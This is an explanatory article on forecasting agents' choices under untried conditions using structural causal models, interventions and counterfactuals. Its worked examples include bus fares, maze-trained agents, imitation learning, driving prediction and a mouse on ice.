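# Predicting how agents behave in unfamiliar situations with causal and counterfactual models

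## What does it mean to predict an agent in a situation it has not met?

Predicting an agent in an unfamiliar situation means forecasting what it will choose under conditions in which its choices have never been recorded. An agent is any system whose choices depend on what it observes and what it is trying to achieve. Examples include a person, a firm, a program that has learned to play a game, and a language model. A bus company that has only ever charged 2 or 3 for a ticket faces this problem when it tries to predict who would ride at a fare of 1. Economists have worked on such questions since the 1940s, mainly to forecast how people respond to taxes, subsidies and other policies. From the 1990s, the computer scientist Judea Pearl developed a general mathematical framework for these questions, the structural causal model, which artificial intelligence researchers have since applied to trained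 systems.

In *Econometric Causality*, Heckman (2008) calls forecasting the effects of untried policies "a fundamental problem in knowledge" that economic policy analysts have to solve daily. The economist Frank Knight described the difficulty as a paradox in 1921 (reprinted in Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day*, 2014). He argued that a problem of knowledge exists only because the future differs from the past, yet we can solve it only to the extent that the future resembles the past. Any forecast for new conditions therefore needs an account of which parts of the situation change and which stay the same.

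For agents, that account usually refers to what the agent wants and how it believes the world works. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, give the example of a bear that hibernates as if it believed that cold makes food scarce. An observer who describes the bear this way can guess what it will do as the climate warms. A list of past hibernation dates alone would not support that guess. Bellot and colleagues connect the same kind of inference to a central problem of AI safety, since developers cannot test a system in every environment where people will use it.

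### A commuter and a bus fare

Each commuter in an imaginary town has a private dislike of buses, U, which is 0, 1, 2 or 3 with probability 1/4 each. A commuter rides the bus exactly when fare + U is at most 3. So far the bus company has set each day's fare at 2 or 3 by tossing a coin, and it is now considering a fare of 1. The table shows what each type of commuter chooses at all three fares.

| Dislike U | Fare 1 (never tried) | Fare 2 | Fare 3 |
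|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | rides | rides | rides |
| 1 | rides | rides | refuses |
| 2 | rides | refuses | refuses |
| 3 | refuses | refuses | refuses |

A policy is the rule, possibly random, by which an agent turns what it observes into a choice. The commuters' policy is deterministic. Someone with a dislike of 1 always boards at fares 1 and 2 and always refuses at 3. However, the company cannot see U, so the same behaviour looks random to it. Heckman criticises many statistical models for not clearly distinguishing the uncertainty an agent faces from the variability an outside analyst sees.

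Writing the town down as a structural causal model takes four ingredients, which Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2021), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, set out as follows:

- a set of background factors, meaning unobserved inputs whose own causes the model leaves out (here the commuter's dislike and the company's coin);
- a set of variables that the model does explain (the fare, and whether the commuter rides);
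- one equation for each explained variable, of the form vᵢ ← fᵢ(paᵢ, uᵢ), where paᵢ stands for the variable's direct causes and uᵢ for its background factors;
- a probability distribution over the background factors.

For the commuter the two equations are:

fare ← 2 if the coin lands heads, 3 if tails

ride ← 1 if fare + U ≤ 3, and 0 otherwise

A mechanism consists of an equation and the distribution of its background factors. The arrow matters because causes run in one direction, while an algebraic equation can be read in either. Pearl (2019), in *The Seven Tools of Causal Inference, with Reflections on Machine Learning*, remarks that only a few decades ago scientists had no equation for the obvious fact that mud does not cause rain. Bareinboim and colleagues also assume that no variable causes itself through some chain of equations, so that fixing the background factors fixes everything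 else, and that each mechanism stays the same unless someone intervenes on it. The forecast for fare 1 depends on that last assumption, because it applies the boarding rule that held at fares 2 and 3 to a fare nobody has paid.

### Association, intervention, counterfactual

Pearl sorts the questions we can ask of such a model into three kinds. Questions of association are about P(y | x), the probability of y among the cases where X turned out to be x. For example, a shop that sees a customer buy toothpaste can raise its estimate of the probability that the customer will also buy floss, without knowing why the two purchases are related. Likewise, the bus company's records show that half of commuters ride when the fare is 2 and a quarter ride when it is 3. But P(ride | fare = 1) is undefined in the company's data, because it equals the probability that the fare is 1 and a commuter rides, divided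 by the probability that the fare is 1, and both are zero.

The company wants to know the probability of an outcome under an intervention, P(y | do(x)). The operator do(x) replaces the mechanism of a variable with a fixed value x and leaves the other mechanisms alone. Under do(fare = 1), the fare equation becomes fare ← 1, so the coin no longer affects the fare, and the boarding rule stays the same. Bareinboim and colleagues compute the probability of an outcome by adding up the probabilities of the background factor values that produce it in the altered model. Commuters with U equal to 0, 1 or 2 ride, so the answer is 1/4 + 1/4 + 1/4 = 3/4. That figure depends heavily on the assumption that dislikes of 2 and 3 are equally common, which cannot be checked against the record because those two types of commuter behave exactly alike at the recorded fares.

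The idea of representing an action by changing an equation came from economics. Bareinboim and colleagues trace it to work by Trygve Haavelmo in 1943, and Robert Strotz and Herman Wold called it "wiping out" in 1960. Pearl often uses an example similar to the bus company's, the question of what will happen if we double the price. Pearl argues that sales data alone cannot answer this, because customers may react differently than they did to earlier price rises unless market conditions are exactly the same as they were then.

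Because a coin set the fares, the town so far hides how far seeing a fare can differ from setting one. Suppose instead that the company had charged 2 on routes where everyone's dislike is 2 or 3, hoping to win these people over, and 3 on routes where it is 0 or 1. At fare 2 nobody would board, as 2 + 2 already exceeds 3. At fare 3 half would, namely those with no dislike at all. An analyst looking at the records would find dearer tickets going with fuller buses. Yet the boarding rule has not changed, and a uniform fare of 2 would still attract half the town and a uniform fare of 3 a quarter. Dislike has become a confounder, an often unobserved common cause that makes two variables move together without either causing the other. (The fare does affect riding here; the confounder is strong enough to reverse the apparent direction of the effect.)

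Bareinboim and colleagues work through a medical case in which the agents are physicians. In their invented population, a quarter of people have a natural resistance to a disease, and a drug helps those people and harms everyone else. Only resistant people develop a certain symptom, and physicians prescribe the drug mostly to patients who show it. Among patients who took the drug, 74% survived, against 32% of those who did not. But if everyone took the drug, written do(drug), 25% would survive, and if no one took it, do(no drug), 40% would. Survival was higher among patients who took the drug because physicians gave it mostly to those it helps. A health official who relied on the first two figures to order the drug for everyone would end that policy.

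To predict what an agent will choose, we have to change something the agent responds to and leave the agent's own decision mechanism unchanged. In the same example, setting the ride variable directly, do(ride = 1), forces people to take the bus, so we learn nothing about who would have chosen to board. In Heckman's description of a policy, a government assigns taxes, subsidies or eligibility, and people then choose. The Mexican programme PROGRESA, for example, paid families to encourage schooling, but in Heckman's account the schooling was still the families' choice.

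### What one refusal reveals

Suppose the company also knows that a particular commuter refused to board on Monday, when the fare was 2. Would this commuter have ridden that morning if the fare had been 1?

A counterfactual is a statement about what would have happened on a particular occasion, given what did happen, had something been different. Pearl writes its probability as P(yₓ | x′, y′), where yₓ is the outcome that X = x would have brought about, and x′ and y′ are what actually occurred. For example, Pearl asks what Joe would earn had he finished college, given his actual salary and his two years of college. Answering takes three steps, usually called abduction, action and prediction.

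1. **Update the background factors on the evidence.** Before Monday each value of U had probability 1/4. Commuters with a dislike of 0 or 1 ride at fare 2, so the refusal rules those values out. That leaves 2 and 3, with probability 1/2 each.
2. **Change the equation.** Replace the fare equation with fare ← 1. Keep the boarding rule, and keep the updated probabilities for U.
3. **Compute.** If U is 2, fare + U is 3 and the commuter rides. If U is 3, the sum is 4 and the commuter refuses. The chance that this person would have ridden is 1/2.

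For the town as a whole, the chance was 3/4. The lower figure is due to the refusal, which shows that this person dislikes buses more than most. How much a past choice reveals depends on the conditions in which the agent made it. A refusal at fare 3 rules out only U = 0, so the chance of riding at fare 1 drops only to 2/3. A commuter who boarded at either higher fare would certainly have boarded at 1.

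*A Causal Framework for Decomposing Spurious Variations* (2023) points out that this procedure covers all three kinds of question. For an association, one updates on the evidence and reads off the result without changing an equation. For an intervention, one changes the equation but leaves the background factors at their original probabilities. Counterfactuals in general require both the updating and the change of equation.

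The order of the steps also matters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) contrasts two patients who did not recover from an illness. Doctors gave the first a drug and then saw that she did not recover, so the probability that she recovered, given the drug and the observation, is trivially zero. We know only that the second patient did not recover. Whether she would have recovered with the drug is an open question, because her failure to recover is also evidence about her immune system and about whether she took the drug. The commuter example shows the same contrast. If the company actually charges 1 and someone refuses, that person's U is 3, and we already know that they do not ride at 1. If someone refuses at 2, the chance that they would ride at 1 is even. The cases differ because only the first refusal was observed in a world where the fare was 1.

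Sometimes the evidence removes all doubt about what would have happened otherwise. Hammond, Everitt and colleagues, in an introduction to causal models for AI safety, describe a Mr Jones whose sprinkler is on whenever it is not raining, and whose grass turns green only if it rains or the sprinkler runs. Mr Jones sees the sprinkler running and the lawn green, and wonders whether the lawn would be green without the sprinkler. The running sprinkler means it is not raining, so if we turn the sprinkler off in the model and keep the weather dry, the grass is not green.

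Both answers depend on knowing the equations. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (2023) describes three kinds of question, each of which requires more knowledge than the last. Questions about association require only a joint probability distribution over the variables. Questions about interventions also require that the arrows between variables represent causes, and counterfactual questions require the deterministic relationships underneath. Bareinboim and colleagues prove that data that answer one kind of question almost never settle a more demanding kind. In their medical example, the full model lets them calculate what would have happened to untreated patients if they had taken the drug. Of those who died, only about 2% would have lived, and of those who survived, only about 11% would still have survived. The physicians had therefore mostly withheld the drug from the right people. No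 trial could measure the first figure, because that would require treating patients who had already died.

### Why most forecasts are interventional

*A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy* (2026) describes questions about interventions as typically prospective and counterfactual questions as typically retrospective. When the bus company forecasts next month's passengers at fare 1, nobody has made their choice yet, so the first step of the procedure has no outcome to update on and the answer is the town-wide 3/4. Most forecasts of agents in new settings are like this. A government weighing a tax, or a developer about to release a system, wants to know what will happen if the conditions change, and P(y | do(x)) is the notation for that.

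Suppose the company wants to offer a fare of 1 on Tuesday to the person who refused on Monday. The forecast is about the future, but Monday's refusal may be relevant to it, depending on whether the person has the same U on both days. The model has not yet specified this. If the dislike is a settled trait, U stays the same and the company should lower its forecast to 1/2. If the dislike comes from a mood drawn afresh each morning, Monday's refusal is uninformative and the forecast returns to 3/4. If the two are equally likely, the forecast is 5/8.

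An introductory essay, *What is a counterfactual?*, makes the same point with games of chance. To replay a game with one thing changed, one must know how the game uses its random elements, including whether the replay keeps the same roll of the die or makes a new one. The Monday counterfactual keeps the background factors the same by definition, because it concerns the same person on the same morning. A forecast for Tuesday can use the same calculation only to the extent that those factors persist. Assuming that a person's tastes persist may be reasonable over a week but doubtful over ten years.

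Pearl's treatment of demand shows what an analyst gains by using knowledge of the present case. In a model that the blog Causal Analysis in Theory and Practice (2007) discusses, the quantity q that buyers want depends on the price p, on an observed condition i and on a background factor u₁:

q = b₁p + d₁i + u₁

The price in turn depends on the quantity, on another observed condition w and on a background factor of its own. Today's price is p₀. What would demand be if someone fixed the price at p₁? Since demand feeds back into price, today's price carries information about u₁, and a forecast from averages would throw that information away. In a linear model the three steps collapse into one line:

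expected demand at p₁ = E(Q | p₀, i, w) + b₁(p₁ − p₀)

The analyst takes the demand expected given everything observed today and adds the causal effect of the price change. The expected demand reflects what is particular to the present market, while the price change would have the same effect in any such market. If the fixed price is to apply tomorrow, the formula also holds only if today's background factors last until then.

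### What "unfamiliar" can mean

Heckman separates three tasks: evaluating a policy where it has already run, predicting its effects in a different environment, and forecasting the effects of a policy that has never been tried anywhere. The commuter example shows that a situation can be new in other ways too, and that some of these affect more of the model than others.

A fare of 1 is a new value of a known variable. The company has seen how people respond to two other fares, so to forecast their response to this one, it only has to assume that the boarding rule still holds one step lower.

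Mechanisms can also change while every visible value stays the same. Bellot and colleagues treat each environment as a separate structural causal model. They say there is a shift on a variable when two environments differ in its equation, in the distribution of its background factors, or in both. Suppose the company cleans its buses, and everyone whose dislike was above 0 now dislikes them by one point less. Then 3/4 of commuters ride at a fare of 2, where the old records show 1/2, so the forecast from the records is wrong even though the fare is familiar. More expensive petrol could have the same effect by raising the limit in the boarding rule from 3 to 4. Unlike a plain fare cut, a change of this kind also raises the question of whether the agent learns of it in time to revise its policy.

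Predicting the response to a new option takes a model of the agent's aims, whereas a new fare needed only a rule of behaviour. When a tram line opens, the boarding rule contains no term for it, but a forecast is still possible if we can say where the rule comes from. Suppose 3 is the full cost of driving, and commuters take whichever way costs them least, choosing the bus in a tie. If the tram has a total cost of 2 and the bus fare is 2, only the commuters with no dislike of the bus will still take it, a quarter of the town. If the 3 were something else, for example a limit on what people will put up with from a bus, the same boarding records would not support that figure. Heckman (2023), in *Econometric Causality*, a set of lecture slides with the same title as the earlier paper, similarly argues that forecasting policies without precedent takes structural models with ingredients nobody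 has experienced before, and that methods for evaluating existing programmes can assess such policies only by running a demonstration. Pearl mentions a parallel use in reinforcement learning, the training of a system by reward, where causal methods help to evaluate policies that include actions absent from training.

An unfamiliar situation may also include new agents. Suppose a taxi firm watches the bus company and responds to a fare of 1 by cutting the cost of the commuters' alternative from 3 to 2. Now only commuters with a dislike of 0 or 1 ride, so the bus carries as many people as it did at fare 2. The boarding rule still holds, but the taxi firm now chooses one of its inputs, the cost of the alternative. Hammond and colleagues describe a similar difficulty for Mr Jones, who sometimes sows new grass and wants to water it. Birds cannot see the seeds from afar, but they can see the sprinkler,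 which runs more often when the grass is new, so watering risks drawing them to the seeds. If the birds had never learned to connect sprinklers with seed, he could water freely, even though his lawn and aims would be the same.

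## Why is a record of past behaviour not enough?

The forecasts for the bus company started from a known boarding rule, but an analyst usually has only a record of what an agent did. Agents that follow different rules can leave the same record and may behave differently only when their surroundings change, which is when a forecast matters most.

### Two agents in a maze

Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety*, used reinforcement learning to train two neural-network agents in a simulated T-shaped maze. An agent walks up the stem, turns left or right, and earns a reward if the arm it chose contains a pill. The floor is either grass or sand. The researchers trained agent A only in mazes with sand and a pill on the left, or grass and a pill on the right. They trained agent B on all four combinations of floor and pill position.

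When the researchers only watched the agents in the two kinds of maze that A knew, both agents found the pill almost every time. The researchers then intervened, in one test by deciding at random whether to move the pill to the other arm, and in another by setting the type of floor at random. The table gives the estimated probability of each choice, based on 1,000 simulated runs. R is the location of the pill and F is the type of floor.

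| Condition | Agent's choice | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|---|
| R = left, observed | left | 0.996 | 0.996 |
| R = right, observed | right | 0.987 | 0.996 |
| do(R = left) | left | 0.536 | 0.996 |
| do(R = right) | right | 0.473 | 0.996 |
| do(F = sand) | left | 0.996 | 0.515 |
| do(F = grass) | right | 0.987 | 0.497 |

(The published table has "grass" and "sand" the other way round in the last two rows. That conflicts with the mazes in which A trained, so the labels here follow the training.)

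Agent A had learned to follow the floor. Once the pill moved independently of the floor, A found it about half the time, no better than guessing. Agent B went to the pill whatever the floor was.

The same researchers found a similar contrast in a maze where a cue at the start indicates which way to turn at the end. One agent had an internal memory and the other had none, yet both turned correctly at least 97% of the time. The agent without memory walked along the wall on the correct side, so its position recorded the cue. When the researchers pushed each agent to the opposite wall halfway, the one with memory still turned correctly with probability 0.996. The one without memory did so with probability 0.107 after one cue and 0.004 after the other.

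### Seeing the pill on the left and putting it there

Agent A's two figures for a pill on the left, 0.996 and 0.536, measure different things, and the exact difference can be derived from the causal model that Déletang and colleagues use. In that model, a hidden variable C, the choice of maze, sets both the pill's location R and the floor F, so C confounds R and F. The agent's choice of arm, T, depends on R and F.

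For an analyst who only watches, the probability of a left turn is an average over the floors that come with a pill on the left:

P(T = left | R = left) = Σ_f P(T = left | F = f, R = left) · P(F = f | R = left)

Now suppose the analyst places the pill on the left. In the altered model we can again average over floors, but two facts simplify the terms:

1. Moving the pill does not change the floor, so each floor keeps its overall probability, P(F = f).
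2. The agent's own mechanism stays the same, and C affects the agent only through the pill and the floor. On a given floor, the agent therefore responds to a pill that someone put on the left just as it responds to one that was there already.

The result is the adjustment formula:

P(T = left | do(R = left)) = Σ_f P(T = left | F = f, R = left) · P(F = f)

The two formulas differ only in their last factor. In the record, a pill on the left always comes with sand, so the first formula gives agent A's success rate on sand, 0.996. If A ignores the pill, it goes left on grass with probability 1 − 0.987 = 0.013. If the two floors are also equally common, the second formula gives (0.996 + 0.013)/2, or about 0.50. The reported 0.536 fits a sample in which about 53% of the mazes had sand.

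However, the formula requires the probability that A goes left when the pill is on the left and the floor is grass, and that combination never occurs in the record. Even with the correct causal model, an analyst would have had to move the pill or the floor to find that probability.

### The causal hierarchy theorem

The maze is a typical case. Bareinboim and colleagues prove in their causal hierarchy theorem that, for almost every structural causal model, knowing all the associations still leaves some questions about interventions open, and knowing the effects of every intervention still leaves some counterfactual questions open.

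In the exact version of the theorem, associations, interventions and counterfactuals are layers 1, 2 and 3. A higher layer collapses to a lower one if every model that agrees with the true model on all statements of the lower layer also agrees with it on all statements of the higher layer. If layer 2 collapsed to layer 1, for example, any model that matched the observed associations would also give the correct effects of interventions. The theorem covers models without causal cycles that have finitely many observed variables, each with finitely many possible values. Models that agree on every counterfactual count as one model, represented by a point in a space. The set of points where any collapse occurs has Lebesgue measure zero. (Lebesgue measure extends length, area and volume to more dimensions. A line in a square, for example, has measure zero.) A model drawn at random from any smooth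 distribution over this space would therefore have zero probability of containing a collapse.

The result is even stronger for the step from association to intervention, where Bareinboim and colleagues find no exceptions. For any true model, there is another that gives the same observations but different effects for some intervention. If the variables are statistically dependent, we can build this other model by having a single background factor drive them all, with none affecting any other. We can also build one when the variables are independent, by adding an effect that does not show up in the data.

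Their example of a concealed effect has four equally common types of patient:

| Type | Takes the treatment? | Recovers? | Would recover if treated? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | no | no |
| 2 | no | no | yes |
| 3 | no | yes | yes |
| 4 | yes | yes | yes |

Half of the treated patients recover, and so do half of the untreated. The data would look the same if treatment and recovery were decided by two independent coin tosses. But if everyone received the treatment, 3/4 of these patients would recover, compared with 1/2 if recovery were decided by a coin toss.

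For the same reason, more data of the same kind do not help. A larger sample gives a more precise estimate of how often each combination of treatment and recovery occurs. Both models imply that each of the four combinations occurs exactly a quarter of the time, so even an infinite sample would fit both equally well. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (Ibeling and Icard, 2021) reaches a similar conclusion. It proves that substantive causal inference without assumptions is possible only in a "meager" set of models, which in topology means a negligibly small set.

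The theorem applies to agents as well. Bellot and colleagues describe a medical AI that acts as if it held a causal model of its surroundings, called its world model. Two possible world models fit everything on record, including the effects of each treatment, but they lead to opposite treatment choices once a second drug fixes the patients' blood pressure.

Observational data can still support causal conclusions, but only in combination with some further assumption. In the maze, for instance, the adjustment formula relied on an assumption about which variables affect which.

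### Copying the wrong cue

In behavioural cloning, a programmer trains a network to predict an expert's actions from what the expert could see, then lets the network act in the expert's place. Putting the network in control tests its predictions under new conditions.

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes how extra information can make an imitator worse. In its example, a network learns to drive from pictures of the windscreen and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. Because braking lasts for more than an instant, the light predicts braking very well in the recordings, but a network that relies on it will brake only if it is already braking. An otherwise identical network that cannot see the dashboard has to attend to the pedestrian ahead, and it drives well. In the paper's terms, an imitator needs p(A | do(X)),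 the probability of the expert's action A if someone set the observations X, to cope with a shift in conditions, but ordinary training gives it p(A | X). The two differ here because setting the brake light by hand would not make the expert brake.

In tests on simple control tasks and Atari games, some programs trained to copy an expert could also see the expert's previous action, for example as a small number in the corner of the screen. These programs needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as those without the extra input, or never did. In Pong, they predicted the expert's moves better on demonstrations kept out of training, but scored lower when they played.

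De Haan and colleagues also cited earlier results by Wang and colleagues, who had trained two networks to drive in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. One network was given the car's recent path as input.

| | With recent path | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error on unseen demonstrations (perplexity) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 144.92 | 268.95 |
| Interventions | 2.94 | 1.30 |
| Collisions | 6.49 | 3.38 |

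The first row is a held-out test, which checks the model against behaviour that was not used to build it. The worse driver scores better on this test. The held-out demonstrations came from the same expert under the same conditions, so the misleading cue also predicted the expert's actions in them.

The 2019 remedy trained one network that could represent every possible choice of relevant inputs, then found the right choice by asking the expert about selected situations or by trying out the candidates. Later researchers have mostly looked for less demanding methods. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) addresses only copiers that repeat the previous action, and its method needs no interaction during training. *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (2023) varies the starting state of the system to find and mask confusing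 inputs, and *GABRIL* (2025) uses records of where the human was looking.

These remedies have not solved the problem. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) describes an experiment in which systems learned people's goals from their choices between pairs of robot movements. The systems picked up the wrong cues in all three robot tasks, even with large numbers of comparisons. According to *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026), the only fix shown to work across different forms of causal confusion is the demanding one of repeatedly asking the expert while the copier runs. Its examples of causal confusion include driving programs that learn that a stopped car stays stopped, and robots that tie their actions to the camera angle and ignore the instruction. In the system it studies, no amount of data would remove the shortcut, because copying an input reproduces part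 of the training target exactly.

Some researchers reject the causal diagnosis and attribute the failures to covariate shift, meaning that a copier's own actions lead it into situations the expert rarely met. The two accounts are compatible in the braking example, where the light misleads the copier only because the copier now controls the brake. On either account, a good score on the expert's recordings is weak evidence about how the copier will behave.

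### When other drivers seem to know the plan

Déletang and colleagues give the example of two agents, one red and one blue, that step left or right in a corridor at the same moment. One leads, and the other copies it, except that it moves at random 10% of the time. An observer cannot tell which agent leads just by watching, because their steps match equally often either way. But if an analyst forces red to step left and blue steps right, blue is probably the leader. The probability that blue steps right is 1/2 if blue leads and 1/20 if red leads.

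A self-driving car has to predict how other drivers will react to its own moves. *Identifying Driver Interactions via Conditional Behavior Prediction* (2021) proposed models that predict what other drivers will do given the car's planned path. But the models learn from recordings in which each driver was already responding to the others. Suppose that, in the recordings, the other car yields at a junction half the time, and drivers enter only after it has yielded. Then P(yield | enter) = 1, while P(yield | do(enter)) = 1/2.

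Tang, Zhan and Tomizuka (2022), in *Interventional Behavior Prediction*, simulated two cars, each 15 metres from the point where their paths cross. The human's car was travelling at 8 metres per second and the robot car at 5. The robot car planned to accelerate hard, up to 10 metres per second. The forecast conditioned on this plan was that the human would always yield and the cars would never collide. When the robot car carried out the plan in simulation, the human sometimes failed to yield and often braked much later than forecast.

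The reason is clearest if we write the forecast step by step. Let hₜ be the other driver's movement at step t and rₜ that of one's own car. Given the starting positions, and if there are no hidden common causes:

P(h₁, …, h_T | r₁, …, r_T) = Πₜ P(hₜ | h₁, …, hₜ₋₁, r₁, …, r_T)

P(h₁, …, h_T | do(r₁, …, r_T)) = Πₜ P(hₜ | h₁, …, hₜ₋₁, r₁, …, rₜ₋₁)

In the first line, each of the other driver's movements may depend on the whole plan, including the part still to come, while in the second it depends only on what that driver could have seen so far.

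Tang and colleagues looked for this error in a real forecasting program, Trajectron++, by measuring how much each part of the car's future path contributed to forecasts of other road users over the next two seconds. The parts of the path between two and six seconds ahead should have contributed nothing, but each contributed about a third as much as the first two seconds did, although the amounts varied widely between cases. Blocking the channel that leaked this information reduced their average contribution to zero. It also made the program look worse on one standard measure of accuracy, because knowing the path now improved the score by 4.8% instead of 13.4%.

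Researchers at the self-driving company Waymo later met the same trade-off in *MotionLM* (Seff, Cera and colleagues, 2023). Revealing one car's whole future path improved their main score by 8.2%, against 3.7% when the model could use only past movements. They attribute the higher score largely to predictions that make no sense as reactions. Suppose a self-driving car is waiting behind another car. In the recordings, the car behind moves forward when the one in front does, so a model shown the whole path may forecast that the front car will move off if the self-driving car drives into its place. The researchers add that using only past movements removes only some of these false associations, since hidden common causes may remain.

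More recent work has taken up this distinction but has not resolved the problem. *Conditional Prediction by Simulation for Automated Driving* (2025) changes one car's path and uses learned policies to simulate the other cars' responses step by step. But *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (2025), a review, found that benchmarks still typically score forecasts that ignore the car's own plan, so they do not test reactions to that plan. *Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems* (2026) argues that giving a predictive model an action as input does not by itself identify how the world would respond to an action nobody chose.

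### When a large record is enough

A sufficiently large and varied record sometimes makes causal assumptions unnecessary, and the two maze formulas show when. They differ only in that one uses P(F = f | R = left) and the other P(F = f). If the floor varied independently of the pill, these would be equal, and watching would give the same answer as intervening. In an even mix of all four mazes, agent A would have missed half the pills, so a record of its behaviour there would have revealed its habit without any experiment. The bus company's coin likewise made watching enough for fares of 2 and 3.

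A larger record is not enough on its own. Suppose the floor and pill were mismatched in one maze out of 20. Agent A would still find about 95% of the pills, and a million more mazes of the same kind would only make that figure more precise. The few mismatched mazes help an analyst who recorded the floor, because every combination of floor and pill now occurs and they can use the adjustment formula to get the right answer, about 50%. An analyst who recorded only the pill and the turn could not make that correction.

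Schulte and Poupart (2024) argue for the objection in *Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal*. An agent that learns from its own exploration has access to whatever its actions were based on, so no hidden factor influences both the action and the reward. They prove that under this condition the conditional probabilities are also the causal ones. The same holds for learning from someone else's record if the learner sees everything the other agent saw, as in the board game Go. This equivalence can fail when the learner sees less. For example, a hockey player knows about their own injury, but a coach who doesn't know about it will misjudge how much shooting affects the chance of a goal.

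That result concerns how the world responds to an agent's actions. To forecast the agent's own choices, we need data in which the conditions it faced varied independently of the other influences on those choices, or a record of whatever linked the two. An outside analyst is usually in the coach's position. For example, companies set prices with customers in mind, and drivers move off when they see a gap.

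Even perfect randomisation covers only the range of conditions tested. Déletang and colleagues trained two more agents to collect a reward in a square room. The reward could be anywhere in the room during the first agent's training, but was always in the southern part during the second's. With the reward in the south, the first agent succeeded with probability 0.988 and the second with probability 0.965. With the reward in the north, the first still succeeded with probability 0.985, while the second fell to 0.230.

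## How is an agent represented in a causal model, and when does it adapt?

In the bus town, a commuter rides if fare + U is at most 3. An analyst can put this rule in a causal model as a fixed equation, like the coin toss that sets the fare. Or the analyst can leave the decision to ride without an equation, write down what commuters want and know, and derive a rule from that. If commuters choose the cheapest way to travel and driving costs 3, the derived rule is the same.

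Both models give the same forecast for any fare, but they disagree if higher petrol prices raise the cost of driving to 4. The fixed equation doesn't include the price of petrol, so it still predicts that half the town will ride at a fare of 2, while the derived rule predicts three quarters. The derived rule is right if the commuters have noticed the price of petrol. Otherwise, the fixed equation is right.

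### Decisions without an equation

A causal influence diagram is a drawing of a model in which the decision has no equation yet. Nature sets the chance variables, the agent sets the decision variables, and the utility variables measure how well the agent is doing by its own standards. An arrow into a chance or utility variable marks a direct cause, while an arrow into a decision variable marks something the agent observes before choosing.

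Hammond and colleagues draw such a diagram for Mr Jones and his lawn. Rain is a chance variable, the sprinkler is a decision, and the greenness of the grass is the utility. Arrows run from the rain and the sprinkler to the grass, because either one turns it green, and from the rain to the sprinkler, because Mr Jones looks at the weather first. The model contains mechanisms for the rain and the grass, but not for the sprinkler. Mr Jones supplies that mechanism by selecting a policy, and the modeller has to assume how he selects it. Modellers usually assume that he maximises expected utility, the average utility over everything that might happen. Under that assumption, he runs the sprinkler whenever it is dry. Once the modeller fills in that policy, the diagram becomes an ordinary causal model.

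Maximising expected utility doesn't settle what Mr Jones does in the rain, because the grass turns green whether or not the sprinkler is on. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* therefore makes the agent's rule for choosing a policy an explicit part of the model. This "rationality relation" lists the policies an agent might adopt for each way the world might work. If it lists several policies, a question can have several answers. For example, the probability that Mr Jones's sprinkler is on could be anything from the probability of dry weather up to 1. An analyst can report the whole set of answers or its upper and lower bounds, or can add a probability distribution over the policies. A rationality relation can also describe agents that settle for a policy within some distance of the best, or agents that act at random.

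### The mouse on the ice

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) use a mouse in a row of three squares to show how a policy can depend on the way the world works. The mouse starts in the middle and chooses left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse reaches the side it chose with probability p = 0.75 and otherwise slips to the opposite side. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9 and on the left otherwise. The mouse gets a utility of 1 if it finds the cheese and 0 if it doesn't.

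A mouse that heads right succeeds if it keeps its footing and the cheese is on the right, or if it slips and the cheese is on the left:

P(cheese | heads right) = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = 0.675 + 0.025 = 0.70

P(cheese | heads left) = p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q = 0.075 + 0.225 = 0.30

So the mouse heads right. Now suppose someone changes q to 0.1, which puts the cheese mostly on the left. A post-policy intervention is a change made after the agent has settled on its policy, so that it cannot adapt. A pre-policy intervention comes before, and the agent takes it into account. (Both terms also cover changes like this one, which replace a mechanism with another random one instead of fixing a value.) The forecasts use the same operations in a different order:

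| Step | Post-policy: the mouse doesn't know | Pre-policy: the mouse knows |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Find the best policy for q = 0.9: head right | Change q to 0.1 |
| 2 | Change q to 0.1 and keep the policy | Find the best policy for q = 0.1: head left |
| 3 | The mouse heads right and finds the cheese with probability 0.30 | The mouse heads left and finds the cheese with probability 0.70 |

Sometimes the order makes no difference. Subtracting the second formula from the first gives (2p − 1)(2q − 1), and the mouse should head right whenever this is positive. If q falls only to 0.6, the result is still positive, so an informed mouse and an uninformed one both head right and find the cheese with probability 0.55. If q falls to 0.1 and the ice gets so bad that the mouse slips three times out of four, making p 0.25, the two changes cancel out. Both mice again head right, and their chance of success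 is back to 0.70. An analyst who knows what the mouse wants can therefore work out which changes make its behavior depend on how well informed it is.

*Reasoning about Causality in Games* points out that, despite their names, pre-policy and post-policy changes differ in what the agent knows, not in when the change happens. A toll that began last month is a post-policy change for a driver who hasn't heard of it, while a tax that starts next year is already a pre-policy change for a firm that has read the announcement and is revising its plans.

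### Mechanisms as variables

An influence diagram for the mouse has arrows from its choice to its position and from its position to the cheese it gets, but it doesn't show that the policy depends on p and q. A mechanised model shows this by adding a mechanism variable for each original variable. For the mouse, these represent the slipperiness of the ice, the odds for the cheese, and the policy. Each has an arrow to the variable it governs, and the first two also have arrows to the policy because the best choice depends on both.

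With these extra variables, one set of rules for interventions covers both kinds of change. If we intervene on the companion variable that holds the odds of where the cheese will be, the effect passes along the arrow to the policy, so the change is pre-policy. If we move the cheese itself, neither the companion variables nor the policy changes. Models without agents usually have no arrows between mechanisms, on the assumption that changing one doesn't affect the others.

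Kenton and colleagues use repeated trials to explain how one mechanism can have an arrow to another, even though probabilities don't physically act on the mouse. Someone puts the mouse on the ice again and again, and it can adapt only to what happened in earlier trials. A change to a mechanism applies in every trial, and we read off the resulting policy once the mouse has stopped adjusting. A change in a single later trial is post-policy, because the mouse has no chance to learn from it beforehand.

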